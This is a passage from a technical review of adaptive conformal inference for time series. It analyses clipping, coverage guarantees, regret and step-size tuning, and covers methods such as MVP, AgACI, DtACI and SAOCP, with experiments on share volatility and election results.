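*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) explains more generally that ACI converts scores of any size into levels on a bounded scale. A forecast error can be arbitrarily large, but the level that would just have covered it always lies between 0 and 1. ACI therefore needs no upper limit on the scores, but as a result its intervals are occasionally infinite or empty.

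To avoid infinite intervals, users often clip the level, setting it to 0 if an update would make it negative and to 1 if an update would take it above 1. On the climbing series, the clipped method gives a finite interval every day but always misses the outcome, so its long-run coverage is zero.

Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, worked out exactly what clipping changes. Their own method gives more weight to calibration scores from similar inputs and clips the level to keep the intervals finite. Let L be the total amount by which updates would have taken the level below 0, and U the total amount by which they would have taken it above 1. Adding up the clipped updates gives

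(err_1 + … + err_T) − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ + (L − U)/γ.

On the climbing series, each miss eventually adds 0.0045 to L. Dividing this by γ gives 0.9 excess misses per step. Adding the permitted 0.1 gives one miss at every step.

Clipping at the top only reduces the number of misses, so a user who wants at least 90% coverage doesn't need empty intervals. They are rare anyway, since at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 the level rises from 0.1 to above 1 only after 1,801 consecutive hits. Clipping at the bottom removes the protection against undercoverage unless L grows more slowly than T, which it does if the widest finite intervals seldom miss. Lai and Raskutti suggest reporting L/(γT), which a user can calculate during a run. A value of 0.02 means that clipping has added 2 percentage points to the miss rate. In their simulations, which included a change point, the clipped method covered between 90.0%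 and 90.1% of outcomes, so clipping can be harmless on ordinary series.

*SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in time series, omits the correction. It clips the level to between ε and 1 − ε and gives a bound of (1 − 2ε)/(γT) for any data. The derivation adds up the updates as if no clipping had taken place, and the climbing series is a counterexample to the bound. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies ACI to safety analysis, correctly restricts the bound to updates without clipping.

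Some applications can avoid infinite intervals. The proof requires an interval that is certain to cover the outcome, and when the outcome is bounded, a finite interval can do this. Zaffran and colleagues mention electricity spot prices, which market rules keep between fixed limits. An interval from the lowest to the highest permitted price works as well in the proof as the whole line, though it is no more informative as a forecast.

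How often infinite intervals occur depends on the data and the step size. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström predicted quality ratings for 6,397 red and white wines one after another, with a step size of γ = 0.014. They applied ACI to both conformal intervals from linear regression and the regression's textbook intervals. Both methods missed 9.9% of the ratings, and their finite intervals averaged 2.40 rating points wide. Five of the conformal intervals and 14 of the textbook ones were infinite.

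Zaffran and colleagues found that infinite intervals can be frequent for some step sizes. Even one makes the average width infinite, which complicates comparisons between methods. They consider either replacing each infinite width with twice the largest forecast error in the data or comparing median widths. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström instead average the widths of only the finite intervals and report the share of infinite ones separately. Leaving infinite intervals out of the average can make a method look better than it is if it produces them whenever the forecast is difficult.

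### Forecasting share price volatility

Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI on the volatility forecasts where a fixed level had failed. They calculated each day's return from opening prices and defined volatility as the squared return. Their forecasts came from a GARCH(1,1) model, in which the variance of today's return is a constant plus multiples of yesterday's squared return and yesterday's variance.

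The nonconformity score was the absolute forecast error divided by the forecast, |V − σ²|/σ², where V is the realised volatility and σ² the predicted variance. If the model were exactly right, the 90% quantile of this score would be about 1.7, and the interval would run from zero to 2.7 times the predicted variance. ACI used the same 1,250-day windows as the fixed-level method, with a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005.

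For the four shares where the fixed level failed most clearly, ACI's local coverage over 500 trading days stayed close to 90%. It never varied more than one would expect from independent misses with a probability of 10%, even for Fannie Mae in 2008. ACI also did well on the other eight series examined, so its success does not depend on the choice of these four.

Part of this success was certain in advance, because the equation from the proof holds for any stretch of the series. Over a 500-day window with γ = 0.005, the shortfall in coverage equals the fall in the level divided by 2.5. If the level starts the window at 0.1, it can fall by at most 0.105, so coverage in that window must be at least 85.8%. A fixed level does not guarantee any such minimum. Coverage stayed much closer to 90%, so the working level cannot have changed much over any window.

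The choice of score contributed to this stability. Gibbs and Candès repeated the experiment with the plain error |V − σ²|, and ACI's local coverage then swung much further from 90%. Suppose the typical daily movement of a share rises from 1% to 5% in a crisis. The variance and the plain errors become 25 times as large, but the errors relative to the forecast may hardly change if the forecast rises with the variance. The right level then stays roughly constant with relative errors, whereas with plain errors it is close to zero in the crisis and far above 0.1 in the calm that follows, and ACI needs many steps to move from one to the other.

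Gibbs and Candès report that a larger step size partly solved the problem. The better remedy is a score whose distribution changes as little as possible, which leaves ACI only small changes to correct. The experiment measured coverage but not width, so it does not show how much wider the intervals became to cover the crisis.

### Predicting county results on election night

The second experiment used data from the 2020 US presidential election. *The Washington Post* had predicted county vote totals on election night with conformalized quantile regression, and Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of its method. Eastern counties tend to report before western ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones. If the counties had reported in random order, their results would have been exchangeable and ordinary conformal prediction would have been valid.

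Gibbs and Candès had data for 3,111 counties. To predict the number of votes for Joe Biden in a county, they predicted the relative change from the 2016 Democratic vote, using the county's ethnic composition, age structure, sex ratio, median income and level of education. They began predicting once 500 counties had reported. Before each new county, they randomly split the counties seen so far, fitted a linear quantile regression to three quarters of them and computed calibration scores on the rest.

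The counties were ordered by time zone, from Eastern to Hawaiian, and randomly within each zone. With a fixed level, local coverage over 300 counties dropped sharply when the time zone changed. ACI kept it near 90% throughout, again with no more variation than independent misses would produce.

ACI's overall coverage had to be at least 89.2% for any ordering of the counties, because there could be at most 21 excess misses in 2,611 predictions. Local coverage is more informative, since a run of 300 counties starting from a level of 0.1 could have had coverage as low as 83%.

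The test was easier than a real election night in two ways. Counties were ordered randomly within each time zone, so there were only a few abrupt changes and cities didn't tend to report late, as they do on a real night. ACI also received each county's result before predicting the next, whereas a newsroom wants forecasts for all outstanding counties at once.

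## What a correct long-run error rate does not guarantee

ACI's long-run guarantee holds for any data, but a forecaster can obtain it without looking at the data. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, describe a forecaster that predicts the whole real line nine times in ten and the empty set once. Only the empty set misses, so the miss rate is exactly 10%, and the number of misses always stays within one of 10% of the forecasts made so far. ACI with γ = 0.005 can have up to 21 misses too many or 181 too few, so the forecaster that ignores the data does better by this measure.

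A method that randomly outputs the whole real line with probability 0.9 and the empty set with probability 0.1 has exactly 90% marginal coverage at every time step. Its sets are still useless as forecasts, because anyone who sees one already knows whether it will cover the outcome.

### Coverage by cancellation

ACI uses the data, but Bastani and colleagues object that it can do much the same thing. Gibbs and Candès call this a natural criticism and say that ACI may have good coverage because it "reactively corrects its past mistakes", not because it has found the right level. If the level alternates between a value at which intervals miss 20% of the time and one at which they never miss, the long-run miss rate is 10%, but no single interval has a 10% chance of missing.

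The steadily climbing series, on which ACI gives nine infinite intervals for every miss, is an extreme case. Bastani and colleagues ran a similar test, with scores that rose in equal steps from 0 to 0.5 over 5,283 rounds and a largest possible score of 1. ACI set its threshold to 1 in most rounds, so those intervals could not miss. If the scores are absolute errors, each interval is twice as wide as its threshold, and ACI's intervals averaged 1.839 in width, compared with 0.5 for intervals that only just reached each outcome.

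ACI did much better on real data. In volatility forecasts for shares of the chip maker AMD from 2000 to 2020, its coverage was slightly closer to 90% than that of Bastani and colleagues' method, although its thresholds fluctuated more. The example with rising scores therefore shows that coverage can come from cancellation, but not that it usually does.

### Multivalid conformal prediction

To fix this, Bastani and colleagues require correct coverage at each threshold value as well as overall. For example, the prediction sets should cover 90% of the outcomes at steps where the method used a threshold of about 0.3. The data-ignoring forecaster fails this test because its coverage is 100% at one threshold and 0% at the other. The user can also name groups of inputs, which may overlap, and require 90% coverage at each threshold within each group. Their algorithm is called multivalid conformal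 prediction (MVP).

MVP needs scores between 0 and 1 and divides this range into buckets (40 in the experiments). Each bucket has a running balance. When the threshold lies in a bucket, a hit adds 0.1 to that bucket's balance and a miss subtracts 0.9, so a positive balance means too many hits. With a single group, MVP chooses the next threshold as follows.

1. If every balance is positive, use a threshold of 0.
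2. If every balance is negative, use a threshold of 1, which always covers the outcome.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring buckets whose balances have opposite signs. Place the threshold at the boundary between them, choosing at random whether it falls just inside the lower bucket or in the upper one.

The two thresholds in step 3 are almost identical, so the random choice between them hardly affects the interval, but it determines which bucket's balance will change. A hit improves the balance if the chosen bucket has had too many misses and worsens it if the other bucket is chosen. A miss does the reverse. MVP sets the probabilities so that these two effects cancel on average, whether the outcome is a hit or a miss. The imbalances then grow only about as fast as random noise.

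This argument fails if the score is likely to fall in the tiny gap between the two thresholds. Bastani and colleagues therefore assume that the scores are not too concentrated, which a user can ensure by adding a little noise to them. Coverage in a bucket used n times then differs from 90% by an amount of order 1/√n in expectation, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chance would make even ideal intervals deviate by an amount of the same order. But the constant in the bound is large. With 40 buckets and one group, the bound exceeds 24/√n, so it is uninformative for any bucket used fewer than 500 times. Bastani and colleagues believe a better analysis would reduce the constant.

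On the rising scores, MVP's thresholds followed the scores closely and its intervals had an average width of 0.526. Another test used 20 overlapping groups of trading days: days divisible by 1, by 2 and so on up to 20. Bastani and colleagues added noise to the AMD returns once for every group a day belonged to, so day 12 received noise six times and day 13 only twice. MVP had close to 90% coverage in every group. ACI, which had no information about the groups, had close to 90% coverage over all days but fell short in most of the other groups, by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points.

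Misses can still cluster even when coverage is correct at each threshold. For example, a method that always uses the same threshold meets this condition if its overall coverage is 90%, regardless of when its misses occur. Requiring correct coverage within groups helps only if the user can describe the difficult periods in advance. Gibbs and Candès also found in simulations that MVP is slow to follow local changes.

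### A case where the timing of misses matters

*When World Models Lie* applies ACI to robots that plan with a world model, a learned simulator of their surroundings. A safety filter replaces the robot's planned action with a safer one if the simulator predicts danger. Because these predictions may be wrong, ACI uses the simulator's recent errors to set a radius, and the filter evaluates the action by the worst state within that radius of the predicted state. In one simulated run, a car enters a slippery zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as the simulator predicts. The prediction error jumps at the edge of the zone, the radius grows, and the filter steers the car away from an obstacle in time.

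If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the paper's guarantee bounds the share of time steps at which the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, this share is at most 30% plus 17/T in a run of T steps, with a probability of at least 95%. In a run of 200 steps, the bound allows the radius to be too small at up to 77 steps.

The paper does not discuss when those steps occur, but the bound would allow all 77 to come in a row, just after conditions change. The arm has to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, and one such run could be enough to topple the vase. The paper calls such failures irreversible and acknowledges that the method provides no formal safety guarantee. Despite this, the method substantially reduced failures in the experiments compared with a filter that did not adapt.

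### ACI under slow drift

To rule out cancellation, we must show that the probability of a miss is close to α at individual steps. Gibbs and Candès do this for ACI when the data follow a hidden Markov model. In this model, an unobserved state of the environment, such as a calm or turbulent market, changes at random, and the next state depends only on the current one. Given the sequence of states, the observations are independent, and the distribution of each observation depends only on the state at that time.

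We also assume, for simplicity, that the forecasting model and the calibration scores never change, and that the level and the hidden state together have already reached a stationary distribution. Such a distribution exists, for example, if there are finitely many hidden states, any state can follow any other, and every level between 0 and 1 can produce both hits and misses. At α = 0.1, one miss cancels the effect of exactly nine hits on the level, so the level can take only finitely many values.

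In this setting, each interval has a marginal miss probability of exactly α, because the long-run miss rate is α and every step has the same distribution. But this is again an average, in which calm and turbulent states may offset each other. Theorem 4.2 concerns the miss probability given the current level and state, M_t. Let α*_t be the right level for the current state, at which the miss probability would be exactly α. Let D be the average distance that α*_t moves in one step, and suppose that a change in the level changes the miss probability by at most L times as much. Then the mean of (M_t − α)² is at most

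L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the level and the right level. If the level is too high, intervals miss more often than α, so the next update lowers it on average. This average correction is larger when the miss probability is further from α. Random hits and misses increase the distance again, as does movement of the right level. In a stationary process these effects must balance, which limits how far the miss probability can be from α on average.

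The first term of the bound comes from the level lagging behind a moving target, and it shrinks as γ grows. The second comes from the random movement of the level and grows with γ. The best step size is γ = √(2D), which gives a root-mean-square error in the miss probability of at most order D^(1/4). Drift must therefore be 16 times slower to halve the bound. The table gives the bound on this error for L = 1.

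| Movement of the right level per step (D) | Best γ | Bound with best γ | Bound with γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0045 | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 11.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 21.4 points | 45.1 points |

For the data-ignoring forecaster, the miss probability is 0 or 1 once the set is known, so its typical error is 30 percentage points. The theorem therefore distinguishes ACI from this forecaster when drift is slow, but not when the right level moves by 0.001 per step and γ stays at 0.005.

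These figures are somewhat optimistic, because L is greater than 1 whenever the right level differs from α in some state. For example, if the right level in a turbulent state is 0.05, the miss probability must rise from 0 to 0.1 as the level rises from 0 to 0.05. L is then at least 2, so the bounds are at least 1.4 times as large.

Theorem 4.1 concerns the miss rate over T steps. The probability that it differs from α by ε or more is at most

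2·exp(−Tε²/8) + 2·exp(−T(1 − η)ε² / (8(1 + η)σ_B² + 20Bε)).

Here B is the largest difference between α and the average miss rate in any one state, and σ_B² is the mean squared difference. The spectral gap, 1 − η, measures how quickly the influence of the environment's past state fades (η is not a step size here). The first term has the same form as a bound for independent misses. ACI's corrections do not weaken it, since a miss makes the next miss less likely. The second term accounts for long stays in a state where ACI misses too often or too rarely. It is small if the drift is slow and the environment does not stay too long in one state.

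For γ = 0.005, the theorem adds little to the general bound, which holds for any data. After 10,000 steps, the general bound limits the deviation to 1.8 percentage points with certainty, while the theorem, even without its second term, limits it only to 5.4 points with 95% confidence. The theorem is more useful at very small step sizes, where the general bound becomes uninformative because it is proportional to 1/γ.

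Gibbs and Candès do not expect their assumptions to hold exactly. In their later paper, they call the fixed model and fixed calibration scores "clearly problematic". Fixed calibration scores, for example, make the right level swing more widely, so ACI has more difficulty tracking it. The theorems are best read as explaining why ACI can work well at single steps and why the step size should be larger when drift is faster.

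### Low regret does not imply coverage

Each ACI update is a gradient-descent step on the pinball loss. Researchers in online learning usually judge such methods by their regret, which is normally the method's total loss minus that of the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. A method has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps, T.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example of a method with no regret and no coverage. The target coverage is 50%, and the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1. The method alternates between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, so its threshold is always 0.1 too low and it misses every outcome. Its pinball loss is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per step. No fixed threshold does better than 0.75, which is 0.25 away from every score and has a loss of 0.125 per step.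 The method therefore has negative regret even though its coverage is zero.

The forecaster that ignores the data has the opposite problem. Suppose the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is 90%. A fixed threshold of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.045. The forecaster instead uses a threshold of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, which gives the same coverage but an average loss of 0.09, so its regret grows by an average of 0.045 per step.

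Low regret does imply coverage in one simple case. If the scores are independent draws from one smooth distribution and the method receives no inputs before choosing its threshold, the threshold is independent of the score. Any threshold far from the right quantile increases the expected loss, so a method with low regret must stay near that quantile most of the time. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that its coverage approaches the target. The result fails once the method has access to inputs, even for independent data. For example, a coin toss could determine whether the score is 0.5 or 1, and a method given the result of the toss could choose 0.4 or 0.9 accordingly, so that its threshold is always below the score.

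In both examples the method varies its threshold while the comparison threshold stays fixed. Swap regret removes this advantage by comparing the method's loss with the loss it would have had if each threshold value had been replaced, wherever it was used, with another value chosen in hindsight. In the alternating example, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 eliminates the loss, so swap regret is 0.05 per step.

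Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret and nearly correct coverage at each threshold imply each other, both overall and within groups, if the scores at each threshold are smoothly distributed. MVP's goal is therefore equivalent to low swap regret within each group, so existing algorithms for swap regret can also achieve it.

They also extend ACI itself to groups. The threshold is the sum of one number for each group that contains the current input. For 90% coverage, a miss raises each of these numbers by 0.9η and a hit lowers each by 0.1η. The proof adds up the updates, as for ordinary ACI, without using regret, and shows that the number of excess misses in any group is at most of order √T. In their experiments, this method approached the target coverage faster than MVP, though it does not guarantee correct coverage at each threshold.

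### Regret measured by coverage

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, measure regret by coverage instead of pinball loss. The gap at each step is the absolute difference between 1 − α and the probability that the interval covers the outcome, given all past data and any random choices the method has made. Training-conditional regret is the sum of the expected gaps over T steps.

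Every gap counts as positive, so errors cannot cancel. Dividing this regret by T gives an upper limit on the error in average coverage, so low regret guarantees correct long-run coverage. The converse is false, because the data-ignoring forecaster has correct long-run coverage but a regret of 0.18T. Its gap is 0.1 each time it issues the whole line and 0.9 each time it issues the empty set.

A useless method can still pass even this measure. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a forecaster can cut that range into thousands of equal pieces and keep the first 90% of each. This set uses no data, yet for any reasonably smooth distribution it covers the outcome with about 90% probability at every step. Liang and colleagues therefore limit the number of separate intervals in a prediction set when they study which methods are optimal in general.

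Their own method, DriftOCP, keeps its threshold fixed for rounds of 3, 9, 27 and more steps, and computes each new threshold from the previous round's scores. After every outcome it checks all recent stretches of the current round. If coverage in any of them is too far from the target, it returns to a round of three steps. For a score function trained on separate data, its regret is of order

- √((N + 1)T) if the score distribution changes abruptly N times,
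- √T + V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) if it drifts, where V is the total change in the distribution.

Both rates leave out logarithmic factors. If the constants were 1, three abrupt changes in 10,000 steps would give an average gap of about 2 percentage points. Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that chooses its thresholds from past scores can have a better worst-case rate.

However, the constants are far from 1. With the alarm threshold the theorem requires, a round beginning at step 1,000 would need about 5,900 consecutive misses to trigger a reset. The simulations used a much lower alarm threshold, at which 20 consecutive misses are enough. They compared DriftOCP with versions of ACI that move the threshold directly, on series with abrupt changes, gradual drift or no change. With large steps, ACI reacted quickly but gave unstable thresholds on the unchanging series, while with small steps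 it lagged after a shift. DriftOCP's regret was similar to that of ACI with the best step size for each series, which a user would not know in advance.

The theory assumes that observations are independent, although their distribution may change. It therefore applies to a drifting series but not to one with volatility clusters, where the probability of coverage given the past can change every day even if the process generating the data stays the same.

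## Choosing the step size

ACI's long-run guarantee holds for every positive step size γ, so it is little help in choosing one. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, three misses in a row make the next interval infinite. At γ = 0.001, the level reaches zero only after 112 consecutive misses, and ACI reacts very slowly to a change. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) calls ACI "highly sensitive" to this choice. In the theory for slow drift, the recommended step size is proportional to the square root of the drift per step, but the drift is not known in advance and may itself change.

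### The cost of adapting when nothing changes

Zaffran and colleagues worked out what γ does to the width of the intervals when the scores are exchangeable and ACI has nothing to adapt to. They assume a calibration set so large that the quantile function Q of the scores is known exactly. An interval at level a then has width 2Q(1 − a) and misses with probability a. For small γ, the mean width over a long run is approximately

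2Q(1 − α) + (γ/2)·α(1 − α)·Q″(1 − α),

where Q″ is the second derivative of Q. The first term is the width at the fixed level α, and the second is the cost of adapting, which grows in proportion to γ.

The extra width comes from random movement of the level. On average, each update moves the level back towards α by a fraction γ of its distance from α, while the randomness of hits and misses adds noise with a variance of about γ²α(1 − α). The two effects balance when the variance of the level is γα(1 − α)/2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.015 at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. The largest scores are usually far apart, so a level below α widens the interval by more than a level equally far above α narrows it. This asymmetry appears in the formula as a positive Q″.

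For Gaussian residuals, the formula gives a relative increase of 0.53γ at α = 0.1 and 2.96γ at α = 0.01. Zaffran and colleagues state that at α = 0.01 the intervals are 1.59% wider for γ = 0.03 and 3.38% wider for γ = 0.05. Their formula gives 8.9% and 14.8% at that level. At α = 0.1 it gives 1.59% and 2.64%, so the stated α is probably a misprint, but 3.38% matches neither level.

The theorem also requires bounded scores. Gaussian residuals are unbounded, so these percentages leave out the infinite intervals that ACI issues when its level falls below zero. At α = 0.01 and γ = 0.03, a single miss when the level is at its target pushes it below zero, and an approximation for small γ is of little use. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the figure is only about a quarter of a percent.

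### Strongly correlated errors

A positive step size can narrow intervals when errors are correlated. Zaffran and colleagues simulated million-step series of AR(1) errors, keeping the overall variance the same for every coefficient. They ran ACI at α = 0.1 with 100 step sizes between 0 and 0.2, and counted each infinite interval as if its threshold were the largest value in the series.

With a coefficient of 0.6, much as with independent errors, adapting only increased the mean width. With high coefficients, the mean width fell and then rose as γ increased. When errors are correlated, a small error today makes a small error tomorrow likely, so ACI can use a narrower interval.

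As the correlation increases, the best γ rises from zero at moderate coefficients and falls again at very high ones. Zaffran and colleagues suggest that the method must react quickly to moderately correlated errors, because today's error is informative for only a few steps. When the correlation lasts longer, the method has more time to react, and a smaller γ then gives more stable intervals and fewer infinite ones.

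On the 500 outcomes of the single path described earlier, with coefficient 0.99, ACI's coverage was 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. The identity from the coverage proof implies that the level in the first run finished where it had started, at about 0.1. The second run had ten fewer misses than the target allows, so its level must have finished near 0.1 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.6, where the threshold was only the 40% quantile of the calibration scores.

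Short series make the choice harder. In another simulation, Zaffran and colleagues predicted 200 outcomes in each of 500 series with a random forest. Small step sizes gave too little coverage, and the shortfall grew with the correlation. Large ones restored coverage but produced more infinite intervals.

### ACI as gradient descent

The methods that tune γ compare step sizes by their pinball loss. To apply this loss to levels, let β_t be the highest level at which the interval would still have contained the outcome. An outcome whose score is larger than 96% of the calibration scores has β_t of about 0.04. ACI covers the outcome if its level is at most β_t and misses it otherwise. The loss of a level a is

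- α(β_t − a) if a is at most β_t (a hit),
- (1 − α)(a − β_t) if a is above β_t (a miss).

If a increases slightly, the loss falls at rate α after a hit and rises at rate 1 − α after a miss. Its slope is therefore err_t − α in both cases. Gradient descent moves against the slope by a step of size γ, which gives

α_{t+1} = α_t − γ(err_t − α) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

This is the ACI update. The α-quantile of β_t minimises the expected loss, and at that level the interval misses with probability α.

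The update uses only the slope of the loss, not the distance between the level and β_t. At a level of 0.1, it makes the same correction for β_t = 0.09 as for β_t = 0.01, although the losses are 0.009 and 0.081. Past losses can therefore distinguish between step sizes that produce the same number of misses.

The theory of gradient descent also limits ACI's loss. Suppose the right level moves by a total distance P over n steps. Gibbs and Candès use a standard result that bounds the average excess loss of ACI by

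3(1 + γ)²(P + 1)/(2γn) + γ/2.

As γ grows, one term falls and the other rises, as in the bound for slow drift. If we ignore the factor (1 + γ)², their sum is smallest at γ = √(3(P + 1)/n).

### AgACI: averaging the interval's two ends

Choosing γ by past interval width and coverage can lead to undercoverage. Zaffran and colleagues found this when they ran ACI with several step sizes and, at each time step, used the one with the narrowest intervals so far among those that had covered at least 90% of outcomes. A version with narrow intervals and good past coverage may merely have been lucky, and its next interval is then more likely to miss the outcome.

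"Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series" proposes aggregated ACI (AgACI), which takes a weighted average of versions of ACI run with different step sizes. It treats the two ends of the interval as separate forecasting problems.

1. Run ACI with each step size on the same model and calibration scores, and replace any infinite end of an interval with a large finite value.
2. Weight the lower ends by their past pinball losses as forecasts of the α/2 quantile of the outcome, and the upper ends by their losses as forecasts of the 1 − α/2 quantile.
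3. Issue the interval between the two weighted averages.

The weights come from Bernstein online aggregation, an existing algorithm that combines forecasts and sets its own learning rates. The user supplies only the list of step sizes and the finite limits. Because the two ends have separate weights, the interval need not be symmetric around the forecast. All versions share the same fitted model, so the extra computation is small.

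In simulations, AgACI reached the target coverage without increasing the median interval width. Susmann and colleagues ran it on 500 independent Gaussian values with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. For the lower bound of the interval, it gave the smallest step size a high weight, which agrees with the theory for exchangeable scores.

AgACI has no coverage guarantee, however. Each version of ACI corrects its own misses, but the average can miss at other times. Picking one version at each step, instead of averaging, would not guarantee coverage either. If two versions each miss 10% of the time, on different days, always picking the one about to miss would give a miss rate of 20%. Susmann and colleagues note that one could bound the regret for each end of the interval separately, but that it is unclear how to derive a coverage bound from this.

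### DtACI: forgetting old losses

Dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), which Gibbs and Candès first called fully adaptive conformal inference (FACI), combines the levels of the versions instead of the ends of their intervals. It starts by giving k versions equal weight, then repeats four steps.

1. Average the k levels according to their weights, and issue the interval at the resulting level.
2. After the outcome, multiply each version's weight by exp(−λ × its pinball loss), where λ is a learning rate.
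3. Take a share σ of every weight and divide the total equally among the k versions.
4. Update each version's level by the ACI rule, using its own hit or miss.

Step 3 limits the influence of old losses. Suppose one version's loss has been 0.01 higher per step than the best version's for 5,000 steps. Without sharing, the two weights would become equal only after the first version's later losses totaled 50 less than the other's. Sharing keeps every weight at or above σ/k of the total, however large a version's past losses.

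Gibbs and Candès used eight step sizes, doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. They chose σ and λ for stretches of n = 500 steps, with σ = 1/(2n) and the λ that would be best if there were no shift. For α = 0.1, this gives σ = 0.001 and λ = 2.8. The minimum weight is then 1/8,000 of the total. The loss of a version whose level is 0.1 never exceeds 0.09, so even a version with no loss would need about 30 steps to catch up with a leader at level 0.1.

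The main guarantee is a bound on regret. It compares DtACI with any sequence of target levels between 0 and 1, not only with a constant level, and it applies to every stretch of n steps. If the targets move by a total of P, DtACI's average expected loss exceeds theirs by at most

(ln(k/σ) + 2σn)/(λn) + λV + 4(1 + γ_max)²·max{√((P + 1)/n), γ_min}.

V is the average expected squared loss, and γ_min and γ_max are the smallest and largest step sizes. The proof adds the extra loss from finding a good version (the first two terms) to the extra loss from gradient descent with the best available step size (the last term). Each step size is at most twice the one before, so some version has a step size within a factor of two of the ideal γ, unless the ideal is below γ_min or above γ_max.

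The theorem requires the largest step size in the list to be slightly above 1, so that the ideal γ cannot exceed every value in the list. The list in the experiments stops at 0.128, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. The argument still works when √((P + 1)/n) is at most 0.128. For n = 500, this means that P, the total movement of the right level, can be at most about 7.

For n = 500 and no drift, the bound is about 0.24, which is very loose given that the right level has an average loss of only 0.045. The bound is still useful because it shows how the error depends on drift. If every level between 0 and 1 has a reasonable chance of being β_t, a small excess loss means that DtACI's level is close to the right one on average. Gibbs and Candès show that the typical distance is at most of the order of the fourth root of the drift per step, plus a term that shrinks as the stretch gets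 longer. ACI achieves the same rate under slow drift with the best γ, but the DtACI result does not need the hidden Markov model or the fixed forecasting model.

### Why a small bias can remain

DtACI gives up ACI's exact control of the long-run miss rate. The reason is easiest to see in a variant of Gibbs and Candès that picks one version at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the weights. Its expected miss rate at a step is the weighted average of the versions' misses. For each version, the ACI rule gives

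err_t − α = (old level − new level)/γ.

With constant weights, these differences would cancel when summed over time, as in the proof for ACI. Each change in a weight leaves a remainder equal to the change times that version's level, divided by its step size. The weights respond to losses, and the losses depend on the levels, so the remainders need not average out to zero.

The miss rate converges to α if both λ and σ shrink to zero, because the weights then stabilize. But old losses would then affect the weights for longer, and DtACI would lose its ability to react to shifts. Gibbs and Candès recommend constant values unless the size of the shifts is known to be stable. With constant values, the long-run theorem gives no useful bound, since the term for σ alone is above 2 for their settings. They found a bias in practice, but it was too small to matter in any of their examples.

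### Stationary, smooth and jump shifts

Gibbs and Candès compared DtACI with AgACI and multivalid conformal prediction (MVP) in simulations where they could calculate the exact coverage probability at each step. The outcomes were independent Gaussians with variance 1 and a changing mean. Each prediction set contained all values up to the (1 − α_t)-quantile of a standard Gaussian, so the right level depended only on the current mean. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

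| Setting | Mean of the outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Always 0 | AgACI and MVP slightly better than DtACI |
| Smooth | Drifts continuously | DtACI and AgACI almost identical, MVP much worse |
| Jump | Alternates between −0.075 and 0.075, then between −1.5 and 1.5, then as at first | DtACI best, AgACI slow to change its step size, MVP fails to adapt |

DtACI performed slightly worse in the stationary setting because all its step sizes are nonzero, so its level keeps fluctuating. In the smooth setting, a single step size works well enough throughout, and discounting old losses brings no benefit.

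The jump setting requires different step sizes at different times. With a target of 0.1, the right level alternates between about 0.09 and 0.11 in the first and last thirds, but between 0.003 and 0.59 in the middle third. AgACI correctly used small steps at first but was slow to increase them when the jumps grew. In the last third it never brought them back down, and it had large coverage errors throughout. DtACI adjusted much faster in both directions.

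On real data, AgACI and DtACI differed much less than in the jump setting, which is tailored to AgACI's weakness. Both kept local coverage close to 90% when predicting the volatility of four stocks. The main exception was Fannie Mae around 2009, when AgACI reacted slowly to the rise in volatility. DtACI did equally well with relative and plain forecast errors as scores, although ACI had needed different step sizes for them. Over 500-day windows, the deviations of DtACI's coverage from 90% had almost the same distribution as they would if misses were independent.

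Gibbs and Candès also used these data to answer the objection that ACI's coverage comes from periods of overcoverage offsetting periods of undercoverage. If it did, DtACI would cover too much when its level is low and too little when its level is high. They grouped the trading days by level and found coverage of almost exactly 90% in most groups.

### SAOCP: experts with limited lifetimes

DtACI must be tuned for stretches of one length, such as 500 steps. In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) aimed for low regret over stretches of every length at once. Their method, strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), combines many small algorithms, called experts, that differ in when they start and stop rather than in step size. The experts adjust the threshold directly, without using a quantile of past scores.

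A new expert starts at every step, using the latest threshold as its initial value. Its lifetime is a fixed multiple of the largest power of two that divides the step's number. With a multiple of 8, an expert that starts at step 63 stays active for 8 steps, one that starts at step 64 stays active for 512, and at most 72 experts are active at step 1,000. Experts that start after a sudden change update their thresholds using only data from after it.

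Each expert uses scale-free online gradient descent (SF-OGD), which divides every step by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far, so the steps shrink over time. SAOCP takes a weighted average of the experts' thresholds, giving weight only to experts whose losses have been lower than those of the combined threshold.

If all scores lie between 0 and R, the regret over any stretch of m steps, compared with the best fixed threshold for that stretch, is at most

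15R√(m(ln T + 1)).

The rate is close to the best possible, but the constant is large. For T = 10,000, the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only for stretches longer than about 2,800 steps.

SAOCP's coverage guarantee is much weaker than ACI's. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove it only for a variant that picks one expert at random. Even then, the coverage error is certain to vanish only if a technical measure of how smoothly the weights change grows slowly enough. The user must also know R in advance. In practice, they estimate R from calibration data, but a later error can exceed the estimate.

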